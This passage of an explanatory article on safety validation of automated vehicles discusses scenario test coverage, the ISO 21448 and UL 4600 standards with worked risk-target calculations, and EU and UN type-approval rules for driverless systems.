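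Learned perception can invalidate such an argument. Suppose a reflection makes the camera's neural network miss the other car when the gap is between 52 and 54 metres. Tests at 50 and 60 metres would both pass comfortably, and their results would not reveal the crash between them. The rest of the vehicle may correct some of these errors. Zhang and colleagues note that if sudden glare hides the car ahead in a single camera frame, the software that tracks objects over time will very likely compensate for the missed detection. The complete vehicle may therefore behave more smoothly than its camera, and testers can check this by running clusters of nearly identical cut-ins.

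Conventional software can also change behaviour abruptly. A vehicle that can either brake behind the other car or move into the next lane has to switch between those plans at some point, and a difference of a few centimetres in the gap may determine which it chooses.

If results don't vary smoothly between grid values, a grid can easily skip a dangerous combination. Values 10 metres apart have a 40% chance of hitting a dangerous band 4 metres wide. If the failure requires an equally narrow band in all three parameters, the chance falls to 6%, and with ten parameters it is about one in 10,000. Halving the steps improves the odds but, with ten parameters, takes about a thousand times as many tests. Covering arrays have the same weakness because they never test values between the listed ones. Some testers place the grid values according to how often they occur in traffic, but Neurohr and colleagues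 caution that this can remove rare combinations that are critical.

### How many tests would be enough

In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019), Christian Amersbach and Hermann Winner of the Technical University of Darmstadt converted the test distance required for a statistical proof of safety into an equivalent number of scenarios. They estimated that this number was about ten times what a developer could feasibly simulate. A factor of ten is encouraging after the enormous totals for full grids, but the estimate relies on the same reasoning as the distance-based proof, and the paper lists representative scenario catalogues and adequate sensor models among the things still missing.

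Their proposal for closing the gap is to test parts of the driving task separately. They divide it into layers, such as detecting objects, classifying them, predicting their movements, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. The position of the sun matters a great deal for detection but not for steering, so tests of the later layers can leave it out. Simpler parts may also need a lower $t$ than the whole system. For nine example scenarios, most of them from PEGASUS, Amersbach and Winner calculated these savings:

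| Coverage required | Whole system | Layers tested separately | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-way | 6.8 million tests | 50,000 tests | About 130 times |
| 10-way | 670 trillion tests | 31 trillion tests | About 20 times |

They used this wide range because nobody had data on how many conditions it takes to make an automated vehicle fail. At one second per test, a single computer would finish the 50,000 tests in 14 hours but would need about a million years for the 31 trillion. Amersbach (2020) likewise found in *Functional Decomposition Approach* that the effort and the saving depend strongly on the required coverage and the step sizes.

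Separate tests also need separate pass criteria. Engineers must translate "no avoidable collision" into a requirement such as how early the camera has to detect a car, and an error in that translation would go unnoticed until someone tested the whole vehicle. Amersbach and Winner accept that nobody has yet proved that tests of the layers can fully replace tests of the complete system.

*Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System in Logical Scenario Parameters* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports complete coverage of a cut-in with 482 tests. The experiment varied the relative speed, the gap and the duration of the manoeuvre, which gave a grid of 11,776 points. Each test also counted as covering a neighbourhood of similar points, which was small where cut-ins were common and dangerous and larger where they were rare or harmless. An algorithm added tests until every point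 was covered, then removed redundant ones.

The researchers gave three rival methods 482 tests each and scored them with the same neighbourhoods. They also measured how accurately each set of tests located the border between crash and no crash, which they knew from testing the grid exhaustively in simulation:

| Method | Coverage | Error in locating the border |
|---|---|---|
| Full-coverage method | 100% | 0.08 |
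| Combinatorial testing | 86.5% | 0.14 |
| Random sampling | 84.3% | 0.19 |
| Importance sampling | 72.0% | 0.07 |

Coverage reaches 100% because the algorithm does not stop until it does. The figure means that every grid point is close to some test, and "close" depends on the researchers' choices. On average, each test represents 24 points. A scaling factor sets the size of all the neighbourhoods, and testers may adjust it to suit their computing budget. Doubling it would allow 100% coverage with far fewer tests. The danger ratings that shape the neighbourhoods come from a model of a human driver, not from the vehicle under test. The method also explicitly assumes that the vehicle performs uniformly across the parameter space, although a tester would want to find out whether it does.

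The last column is better evidence, because it compares the tests with what the simulated vehicle did. The new method clearly beats random and combinatorial testing on that measure. But importance sampling locates the border slightly better than any other method despite having the lowest coverage, so a higher coverage score did not mean more knowledge of where the vehicle fails. The full-coverage method still has a practical advantage for test organisations, because it produces the same list of tests for every manufacturer, whereas importance sampling adapts the list to each vehicle.

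### Autopilots that fail the easier test

Li and colleagues argue that most test methods fall short in validity, effectiveness or both. A test is valid if its result reflects the quality of the driving. Many searches for critical cases are invalid because they create crashes that no vehicle could avoid. Other researchers examined 192 accidents generated by one search tool and attributed 151 to the simulated traffic rather than the automated vehicle. With another method, the simulated traffic was at fault in all 1,109 accidents.

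A pass is equally uninformative if the vehicle would have passed without reacting. Li and colleagues describe two cars approaching a merge at the same constant speed, with a danger zone that extends 5 metres on either side of the merging point. If one car is more than 10 metres further from that point than the other, they cannot collide, even if the automated vehicle ignores the other car. A test in which another car cuts in 100 metres ahead at the same speed has a similar problem.

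An effective method finds defects quickly, comprehensively and with few resources. Counting crashes can exaggerate a method's effectiveness. One tool produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct, and the other 48 differed from them only in details irrelevant to the driving.

The deeper objection to concentrating on hard cases is that it assumes a vehicle that passes one will also pass the easier ones, a property that Li and colleagues call rationality. They tested eight openly available autopilots in simulation on merges, lane changes and junctions. Four were built from separate modules and four used AI from end to end. Five of the eight, including all four AI autopilots, passed some cases but failed easier ones. The AI autopilots did this in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the affected scenarios.

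Coverage also requires what the paper calls determinacy, which means that a vehicle that passes a test should also pass if the test starts from any later moment in the same run. None of the eight autopilots met this condition when accelerating, and only one did when braking. When a test began at 27.5 m/s, Apollo, one of the modular systems, needed 26 metres more to stop than it did from the same speed after braking from 30 m/s. Li and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are impossible at present and that developers should design autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. They find it hard to imagine how to ensure rationality in an end-to-end AI system.

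This critique can be partly answered. The autopilots are open systems running in simulators, so the results don't show how common these faults are in commercial vehicles. Some of the braking difference may come from the test set-up, because an autopilot that starts at 27.5 m/s has no sensor data or planning from the preceding seconds. The critique also assumes that other road users obey the rules, but real ones often don't. A developer can instead keep the rule-breakers in the tests and use a model of a competent driver to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

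The objection to extrapolating from hard cases to easy ones is sound, but it does not apply to random or importance sampling, which can estimate even an irrational vehicle's failure rate. Developers can also test for irrationality directly by running a random selection of the easier cases. If a vehicle fails 1.7% of them, 200 tests have a 97% chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails one in a million, the same chance requires about 3.5 million tests, and scenario-based testing was attractive because it promised to avoid testing on that scale.

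## Setting targets and arguing about remaining risk

Some risk remains however well a developer chooses its tests, and someone has to decide whether that risk is small enough. Two standards guide the decision. Under ISO 21448, the developer starts with an acceptable rate of harm and uses it to work out how much testing is required. Under UL 4600, the developer writes an argument that the vehicle is safe, and an independent assessor examines the argument. Neither standard sets an acceptable risk or a minimum coverage, so the result depends heavily on what the developer assumes.

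### Hazards when nothing has broken

Suppose an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard. No part has failed and the software is running as written, but the driver behind may not stop in time. The current edition of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) uses this kind of error to explain triggering conditions. The system's limited ability to tell signs from cars is a functional insufficiency. The circumstances that lead to the mistake, perhaps a sign just beyond a bend, are the triggering condition.

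ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification itself. If the specification leaves out an unusual road sign, the system may mishandle that sign however good its camera is. A broken camera falls under ISO 26262 instead. SOTIF includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supposed to be supervising, but excludes cyberattacks.

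An error of this kind causes harm only in certain circumstances. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, gives the example of a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof. The automated vehicle behind does not recognise the ice and so fails to leave a longer gap, but this can lead to a collision only if the ice slides off. A badly designed swerve around falling ice can also end in a collision, either with the ice or with a vehicle in the next lane.

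### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. For a known hazardous scenario, engineers look for the insufficiency behind it and then improve the system or restrict its use. For the road sign, they might limit how hard the car brakes until the radar and the camera agree. They test the sensors, planning software, brakes and steering, and then the whole vehicle. If the vehicle now handles the scenario safely, the scenario moves to Area 1.

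Developers can't write tests for unknown scenarios, so they have to search for them, mainly through long drives with test fleets on real roads. Each discovery moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. In the preliminary version of the standard, ISO (2019) asked developers to reduce Area 3 as far as they could with acceptable effort. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the 2022 edition is stricter and requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets a stated acceptance criterion. Developers must also monitor vehicles after release, partly to check whether their estimate of that risk was accurate.

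The 2019 text suggests picturing the size of each area as the share of scenarios in it. This can mislead because the share, like a coverage score, ignores how often each scenario occurs and how severe its outcome is. If Area 3 consists of a heavy tail of very rare scenarios, finding them one at a time will hardly shrink it.

The 2022 edition is still current. ISO registered a project for a second edition in October 2025 and had a working draft by July 2026.

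### From acceptable harm to hours of testing

Before setting a target, the developer needs an acceptance criterion, a rule for how much risk is tolerable. ISO 21448 allows several principles for choosing one. Under a "positive risk balance", the system must prevent more harm than it causes. Under the French principle GAMAB, it must be at least as good overall as an existing system. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) reports that developers rely heavily on figures from databases of fatal accidents and recordings of ordinary driving.

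The standard's example for emergency braking compares needless braking with the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of these collisions gives the average distance between them, and the system must not brake needlessly more than once per that distance, on average. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this limit is cautious in one respect, since most needless braking does not end in a crash. But it is also generous, because it assumes that the system prevents every rear-end collision, which real systems do not do.

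The comparison becomes less cautious if the developer estimates how often needless braking does end in a crash. An annex to ISO 21448 divides the path from error to injury into steps:

$$A_H = R_{HB} \cdot P_E \cdot P_C \cdot P_S$$

Here $A_H$ is the acceptable rate of harm and $R_{HB}$ is the rate of the hazardous behaviour, in this case needless hard braking. $P_E$ is the chance that the braking happens where it could do harm, for instance with another vehicle close behind. $P_C$ is the chance that nobody then controls the situation, and $P_S$ is the chance that the resulting collision causes injury of the specified severity. Solving for $R_{HB}$ gives the tolerable rate of needless hard braking.

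Suppose the acceptable rate is one serious injury in 100 million hours ($10^{-8}$ per hour), and the three chances are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.01. Then

$$R_{HB} = \frac{10^{-8}}{0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.01} = 2 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per hour},$$

or one needless braking every 5,000 hours. The 95% rule for test kilometres works for hours too, so the validation target $\tau$ is

$$\tau = \frac{\ln 20}{R_{HB}} \approx \frac{3}{2 \times 10^{-4}} \approx 15{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

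without a single needless braking. A hundred cars running day and night could complete this in just over six days.

If the developer counted serious injuries instead, the same rule would require 300 million hours, or about 340 years for the hundred cars. That is 20,000 times as many hours, and the whole difference comes from the three estimated chances.

### How much the guesses matter

The target is proportional to each of the three chances, so errors in them multiply:

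| Assumption | Tolerable rate per hour | Hours without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 15,000 |
| Exposure 0.1 instead of 0.05 | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 30,000 |
| Not controlled 0.5 instead of 0.1 | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 75,000 |
| Serious injury 0.1 instead of 0.01 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 150,000 |
| All three chances three times as high | $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 404,000 |
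| All three chances a third as high | $5.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | 555 |

Between the last two rows, the test time for the hundred cars varies from five and a half months to five and a half hours, even though a factor of three is a modest error for a quantity such as how often the driver behind fails to react. If all three chances are really three times the original values and the developer stops after 15,000 hours, the test supports a limit on serious injuries that is 27 times too high. The 95% confidence doesn't cover this error, because it applies only to the count of braking events. Betschinske and colleagues note that the calculation includes no confidence level for the three chances.

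*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, describes three faults in the annex's example. One is that each probability should be conditional on everything that came before it, but the formula omits some of these conditions. If a car brakes needlessly mostly at high speed, for example, the resulting collisions will be worse than the average rear-end collision, so an injury rate from general accident statistics would be too low.

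They also object that the example treats one hazardous behaviour as the only cause of the harm. Suppose ten errors can lead to the same injury. If each is allowed a tenth of the acceptable rate, each needs 150,000 hours without an occurrence, although the same hours count for all ten. A developer can keep the requirement at 15,000 hours by treating the errors as one group and allowing none of them in that time, but must then apply the highest chance of injury among the ten to the whole group.

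The third objection matters most for automated driving. The annex assumes that the developer knows the three chances from field data, but those chances depend on the vehicle. A car designed for traffic jams, or one that tends to take motorways, will follow lorries more often than the average car, so it is more exposed to falling ice. The chance of control changes too. If a driver-assistance system brakes for a sign, the driver can press the accelerator, but if the vehicle is empty, only its software and the people around it can respond.

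Putze and colleagues propose adding up every path to the harm $H$, from triggering condition $T$ through hazardous behaviour $B$ to hazardous event $E$:

$$P(H) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B \mid T)\,P(E \mid B,T)\,P(H \mid E,B,T)$$

A hazardous event combines the hazard with a scenario in which it can do harm, such as a short gap and ice falling from the lorry. The formula corrects for the missing conditions and includes all the listed causes, but the developer must estimate many more quantities. Like Hungar's sum over all hazards, it also depends on a complete list.

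ISO 21448 already addresses these objections in part. Under its definition of a validation target, meeting one acceptance criterion may take several targets, and according to Putze and colleagues, the annex uses artificial values without presenting them as real. But the standard's binding requirements would not stop a developer from using such guesses, or no numbers at all. Putze and colleagues found that the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy allow a purely qualitative assessment.

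### Fewer hours, more assumptions

As with test kilometres, many good vehicles would fail a target of no events. A developer can plan to permit one event, but must decide this before the test starts and then needs about 23,700 hours. Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending a test after an event, because a bad vehicle would get extra chances to pass. Repeating the test after software changes that don't help has the same effect. With three attempts, a vehicle exactly at the tolerable limit has a 14% chance of passing, up from 5% with one.

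They examined ten ways of reducing the hours and found none free of substantial shortcomings. One of the more promising is to split the hazardous behaviour into two quantities that are easier to measure, the rate of the triggering condition and the chance of an error when it occurs:

$$R_{HB} = P(\text{error} \mid \text{trigger}) \cdot R_{\text{trigger}}$$

Suppose road signs are the only trigger for needless braking, and recordings show with 97.5% confidence that the vehicle passes at most one such sign per hour. To stay within the tolerable rate, it may brake needlessly at no more than one sign in 5,000. About 18,400 passes without an error would show this, again with 97.5% confidence. The 2.5% error allowances add up to 5%, so the combined result holds with at least 95% confidence. At one second per pass, a simulator would finish in about five hours.

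Scenario-based tests can support a claim about risk in this way, but the result is only as good as the simulated camera and the list of triggers. In his University of York article, Burton suggests another option, which is to estimate the failure rate from near misses, since they are much more common than accidents. That estimate depends on a model of how near misses turn into accidents. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that no method they studied can fully replace driving on real roads.

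The hours driven on real roads must also be representative. Betschinske and colleagues quote the standard's requirement for "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", which for road tests means choosing suitable routes. The standard gives no percentage for "sufficient". *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends dividing the overall criterion into targets for each scenario class, including a required coverage level and a confidence bound. This would prevent easy hours in one class from making up for missing tests in another.

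Separate limits can also make a system more useful. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how much sensor noise a driving model can tolerate and finds that a single limit for all scenarios is needlessly strict in four of the six. Its proposed argument uses a separate noise limit for each scenario and a cap on the share of severe failures, but leaves open what level of risk would justify release.

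### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 has no equivalent of the 15,000 hours. The standards organisation UL published the first edition in April 2020. According to UL's listing for *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the most recent edition is the third, which came out in March 2023 and added requirements for automated lorries.

A traditional safety standard prescribes what to do, such as a braking test with a dummy pedestrian. ULSE's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) describes a webinar in which Koopman explained that UL 4600 is goal-based. A developer might claim that its vehicle avoids pedestrians because it steers around those it detects and stops when it can't steer around them. The developer must then support both parts of the claim with evidence. Koopman, who worked with UL to develop the standard, defends this flexibility as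 a way to ensure safety without holding back a fast-changing technology.

The standard contains long lists of prompts, each naming something the safety case should address, such as how a software update affects the indicators that the company monitors. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes five kinds of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfalls. Like a catalogue of scenarios, the lists help developers avoid overlooking things, but they are not exhaustive. UL expects design teams to add whatever else matters for their vehicle and ODD, and calls its own requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient.

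According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety, no acceptable level of risk and no benchmark for road-testing prototypes. It therefore sets no minimum coverage either. Even where it asks for measurements, the developer chooses the threshold. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a draft of the standard that required developers claiming adequate perception to report how often the system misses objects and how often it detects ones that aren't there, but left the choice of further evidence largely to them.

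The developer assesses its own safety case, and then an independent assessor examines it. The assessor may be a company employee, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* adds that the company receives no special certification and does not have to announce that it complies, so the public may never learn how demanding the assessment was.

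### A fragment of a safety case

The parts of a safety case fit together as in this fragment for the imaginary motorway system, which uses the figures from the calculation above:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within the ODD, needless hard braking causes less than one serious injury per 100 million hours. |
| Argument | Such braking does serious harm only if a vehicle is close behind, its driver fails to react and the collision is severe. Given these chances, one needless braking per 5,000 hours is tolerable. |
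| Evidence | 15,000 hours without needless hard braking on routes that represent the ODD; measured gaps to following vehicles; data on drivers' reactions and on injuries in rear-end collisions. |
| SPI 1 | Needless hard braking in the fleet: no more than 2 events per 10,000 hours. |
| SPI 2 | Vehicle close behind: no more than 5% of driving time. |

Safety performance indicators (SPIs) link the safety case to what happens on the road. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an SPI as a measurement with a threshold that is tied to a claim in the safety case. A measure of passenger comfort, such as smooth cornering, is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to correct the safety case.

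SPI 2 checks one of the guesses behind the 15,000 hours. Suppose other drivers become impatient with the automated car's cautious style and follow closely 15% of the time. The estimated rate of serious injuries triples, even though the car's own braking is as good as before. The indicator is still imperfect, because the risk depends on whether someone is close behind when the car brakes. If dense traffic causes sensor errors, needless braking will happen mostly when other vehicles are close.

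A single event does not always disprove a claim. In Koopman and Kane's example, the budget is one incident per 100 million km, and an incident might be the one allowed or part of a worrying trend. Only the whole fleet's record can show which. In the fragment, three needless braking events in the fleet's first 5,000 hours would be three times the permitted average, but at least that many would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the true rate were exactly at the threshold.

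UL 4600 requires some SPIs to be leading indicators, which give early warning, as well as lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes that have already happened. A fleet of a hundred cars driving ten hours a day would brake needlessly once every five days at the tolerable rate, so a tenfold increase would show up within days. At the acceptable rate of serious injuries, the same fleet would go about 270 years on average before the first one.

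The standard thus treats unknown hazards largely as something to look for throughout the vehicle's life. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company can reduce the vehicles' speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in the worst case, ground the fleet. Ratiu and colleagues list several reasons this may fail. A claim can be false even though its indicator hasn't crossed the threshold, a large safety case has too many claims to monitor, and a leading indicator may not give enough time to react.

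### When is it enough?

Under ISO 21448, a developer has done enough when the remaining risk is below the acceptance criterion and no known scenario poses an unreasonable risk to specific road users. Because of the second condition, a car with few accidents overall would still fail if it regularly overlooked people in wheelchairs. Under UL 4600, an assessor judges whether the argument is sound, the evidence supports it and the developer has dealt with the standard's prompts. UL 4600 gives no number for acceptable risk, but EU approval rules include an indicative one.

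The two standards work well together, and UL 4600 permits developers to follow ISO 21448 too. The 15,000 hours then become one piece of evidence in the safety case, in which developers must also explain where the three chances came from. An annex to ISO (2021), a draft of the 2022 edition, gives examples of arranging a SOTIF argument as a diagram of goals and evidence.

They differ more in their idea of safety. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025), who co-developed the standard, objects to the usual automotive definition, the absence of unreasonable risk, because it amounts to not being dangerous enough for a recall. He compares it to calling food non-toxic, which doesn't mean anyone would want to eat it. In a talk, Koopman (2024) defined "acceptable" as meeting every safety constraint, as shown by a safety case, which would rule out trading a breach in one area for better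 results elsewhere. ISO's definition is broader than he suggests, since it calls a risk unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable. But developers can calculate an injury rate much more easily than they can establish what those standards require, so in practice they may focus mostly on the rate.

### Cases written to persuade

Critics of safety cases worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that has to show its car is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop once it has enough. A well-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe.

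UL 4600 defines a safety case as "compelling" as well as valid, but an argument can be compelling because it is well written. The 15,000-hour target could easily persuade through its presentation, since a reader sees a precise target and a clean test record, while the chance of 0.01 that contributes most to the reduction may be in an appendix. A developer that finds the target too expensive also has an incentive to reconsider the three chances, and lowering each by a fifth would nearly halve the hours.

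UL 4600 provides some protection against this through its pitfall prompts and independent assessment. Koopman and Kane's main answer is the SPI. They accept that a developer may have forgotten a reason why a claim could be false, or relied on an assumption that doesn't hold on real roads. An SPI is meant to reveal such mistakes, whatever the developer believed. SPIs are well suited to errors that leave frequent traces, such as needless braking, but less so to rare accidents without warning signs. Another weakness is that the people who wrote the safety case usually choose the indicators and thresholds.

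Ratiu and colleagues suggest that engineers test each claim in the argument by writing down a "challenge claim" that would undermine it, then looking for evidence that the challenge is true. An engineer might challenge the fragment above by claiming that the car brakes needlessly most often in dense traffic, where a vehicle is nearly always close behind. If recordings confirm this, the exposure of 0.05 could be closer to 1, and the target would rise from 15,000 hours to 300,000.

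They also propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If the fleet has an accident before any lower-level SPI crosses its threshold, the set of indicators was inadequate and the company needs to add to it.

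## What European and UN approval rules require

A developer can follow ISO 21448 and UL 4600 without any public authority examining the result. To sell a vehicle in Europe, the developer also needs type approval, in which an authority assesses the vehicle type before it goes on the market. EU approval rules for driverless vehicles have relied on scenarios since 2022. Under a UN regulation that may take effect in early 2027, manufacturers will also have to state how they measure ODD coverage and what level they aim for.

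### Scenarios in the EU regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles in three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport along a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. It leaves Level 3 cars, such as the imaginary motorway system, to a separate UN regulation on lane keeping. Manufacturers have to document how they selected three kinds of scenario:

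- Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable, non-critical interactions with other road users inside the ODD.
- Critical scenarios involve edge cases or the system's own insufficiencies, and lead to emergency operation. Heavy rain, low sun in a camera, human error and lost connections can all cause them.
- Failure scenarios start with a broken component, in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle.

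The second definition mixes criticality with exposure, because it describes edge cases as conditions with an exceptionally low probability. A cut-in at a dangerously short gap calls for emergency braking, but it may happen every day on a busy road, so it is hardly an edge case. A manufacturer that reads the definition narrowly could leave such cut-ins out of both the nominal and the critical list.

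An annex sets out how to derive scenarios from the ODD. The manufacturer lists the elements of the ODD, then the events each element can produce, then the response each event requires. For example, if a driverless shuttle's route includes a road with two lanes in each direction, other vehicles are an element of its ODD. One may cut in from the next lane, and the shuttle then has to give way, slow down, and either follow the other vehicle or stop. This entry is a functional scenario with a rough pass criterion, and adding ranges for the gap and the closing speed makes it a logical scenario.

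Manufacturers must not limit these ranges to values they have already recorded. Suppose the recordings from the route contain no cut-in with a gap under 15 metres, and the closing speed is 18 km/h (5 m/s). A shuttle that reacts after half a second and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs a gap of only 5 metres. It would pass every test based on the recordings, and its limit would be found only by extending the range, for example down to 3 metres. The rule widens the ranges within a row, but it does not help with an event that has no row.

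### One death in ten million hours

Under the EU regulation, a risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because this test compares overall risk, fewer injuries to passengers could make up for more injuries to cyclists. ISO 21448 has a separate condition for specific road users that is meant to prevent this.

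Manufacturers set their own acceptance criterion, but a footnote in Annex II suggests $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative value, based on EU accident data for cars, lorries, buses and coaches. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change Annex II, so the figure is still current.

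Supporting it by driving alone, at 95% confidence, would take

$$\frac{\ln 20}{10^{-7}} \approx 30 \text{ million hours}$$

without a death. A hundred cars running day and night would need 34 years. How strict the criterion is per kilometre depends on speed:

| Average speed | Distance per death | Test distance without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 200 million km | 600 million km |
| 40 km/h | 400 million km | 1.2 billion km |
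| 100 km/h | 1 billion km | 3 billion km |

A shuttle averaging 20 km/h could meet the criterion with roughly the same death rate per kilometre as German traffic overall in 2012, while a vehicle averaging 100 km/h would need a clearly lower rate than human drivers on German motorways.

Even a commercial fleet would take years to gather the evidence. The EU's small-series scheme, which first allowed driverless vehicles onto the market, limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take five and a half years to reach 30 million hours.

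Manufacturers therefore have to break the figure down, much as in the ISO 21448 calculation. Suppose a manufacturer allots 1% of it to needless hard braking and estimates that such braking kills someone once in 200,000 times. The tolerable rate is then $10^{-9} / (5 \times 10^{-6}) = 2 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour and the test takes 15,000 hours, both the same as in that calculation. The EU figure does not determine the 1% or the one in 200,000.

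The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published guidance on these choices. An appendix to its interpretation of the regulation covers safety targets and acceptance criteria, and *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) adds a volume on approval tests and the ODD.

### Fixed tests for parking

The amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), prepares for approving valet-parking systems in unlimited numbers. The Commission wanted extra safety requirements and a list of basic test scenarios before lifting the small-series limit for these systems. The vehicles may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path. This is stricter than the general rules, from which the amendment expressly departs.

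In one of the tests, testers place a small object in the vehicle's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve, near the top of a downward ramp, on the flat just beyond it, and in the middle of a parking space. The vehicle must stop, then continue once they remove the object. Other tests cover crossing traffic, right of way, and a person switching the system off from inside or outside.

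The prescribed tests still leave much for the approval authority and the manufacturer to decide. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for more scenarios. The manufacturer picks the scenarios that suit its ODD and specifies the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. If a system can't detect anything shorter than a metre, its manufacturer could declare a metre-high object, and the prescribed tests would then not include a crawling toddler. The duty to avoid all collisions would still apply, but it would be up to the authority to ask for a test of it.

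### The legal state of UN Regulation No. 185

UN Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving much more broadly, including Level 3 cars. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, voted for it at its 22–26 June 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations notified governments on 30 July, and the text will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 Agreement object within six months. It would then take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that had objected or announced they would not apply it yet.

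The EU will probably add the UN regulation on automated driving systems to its own approval rules soon afterwards. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview on a law-firm blog, manufacturers are expected to need approval under the regulation to sell vehicles at Level 3 or above in the EU.

WP.29 also produced a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate 1998 agreement. It is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and it has legal force only once a country writes it into national law. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, is updating its voluntary guidance. The update may cover testing methods, and the agency is taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

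### What manufacturers have to show about coverage

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, a company that sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs. According to Foretellix, the manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation, and show that the scenarios include nominal, critical and failure situations. A critical situation requires prompt action to avoid or soften a crash. If Foretellix's paraphrase is accurate, this definition avoids the difficulty with the EU one, because a dangerous cut-in counts as critical however common it is.

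The manufacturer must also explain how it selects scenarios from this larger set, including some in which the vehicle must fall back to a safe state, and how it explores the parameter ranges. The central duty, in paragraph 7.3.2.16(a), is for the test plans to explain how the selection gives "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that judgement. For the imaginary motorway system, the boundaries would include rain just above the permitted 10 mm/h, and the manufacturer would need tests on both sides of the limit.

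An annex allows coverage to be measured by the scenarios used in a test or by the abilities the vehicle demonstrates, and the results can differ. For example, a test team may plan a cut-in that requires emergency braking, but the automated vehicle may slow down early and need only light braking. The scenario still counts as covered, even though the run provides no evidence about emergency braking.

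Assessors then check whether simulation, test track and public road tests together provide enough coverage to support the claims in the safety case. Suppose simulation fills 57 cells of a 60-cell coverage table, the track fills 12 and the road fills 30, and together they fill all 60. If the track and road tests share four cells, 22 cells contain only simulated tests. The combined score of 100% is then only as reliable as the simulator, which is why the rules also require manufacturers to show that their virtual tools are credible (UN News, 2026).

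Foretellix also writes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. It cites no paragraph for this, and the paragraphs it does quote include real-world testing among the sources of evidence. A more defensible reading is that reporting distance alone does not meet the requirement to state metrics and targets for ODD coverage.

### Who decides what is reasonable

WP.29 deliberately set no coverage percentage. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, also reports that the draft global technical regulation contains no single performance metric. An assessor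 therefore has to judge whether the manufacturer divided the domain sensibly, chose a suitable metric and set a high enough target.

This flexibility has a good technical justification. Suppose one manufacturer tags only the surrounding vehicles and reports 100% coverage, while a competitor with the same recordings also tags rain and darkness and reports 90%. If the legal minimum were 95%, the competitor would fail, and it could most easily pass by deleting the extra tags.

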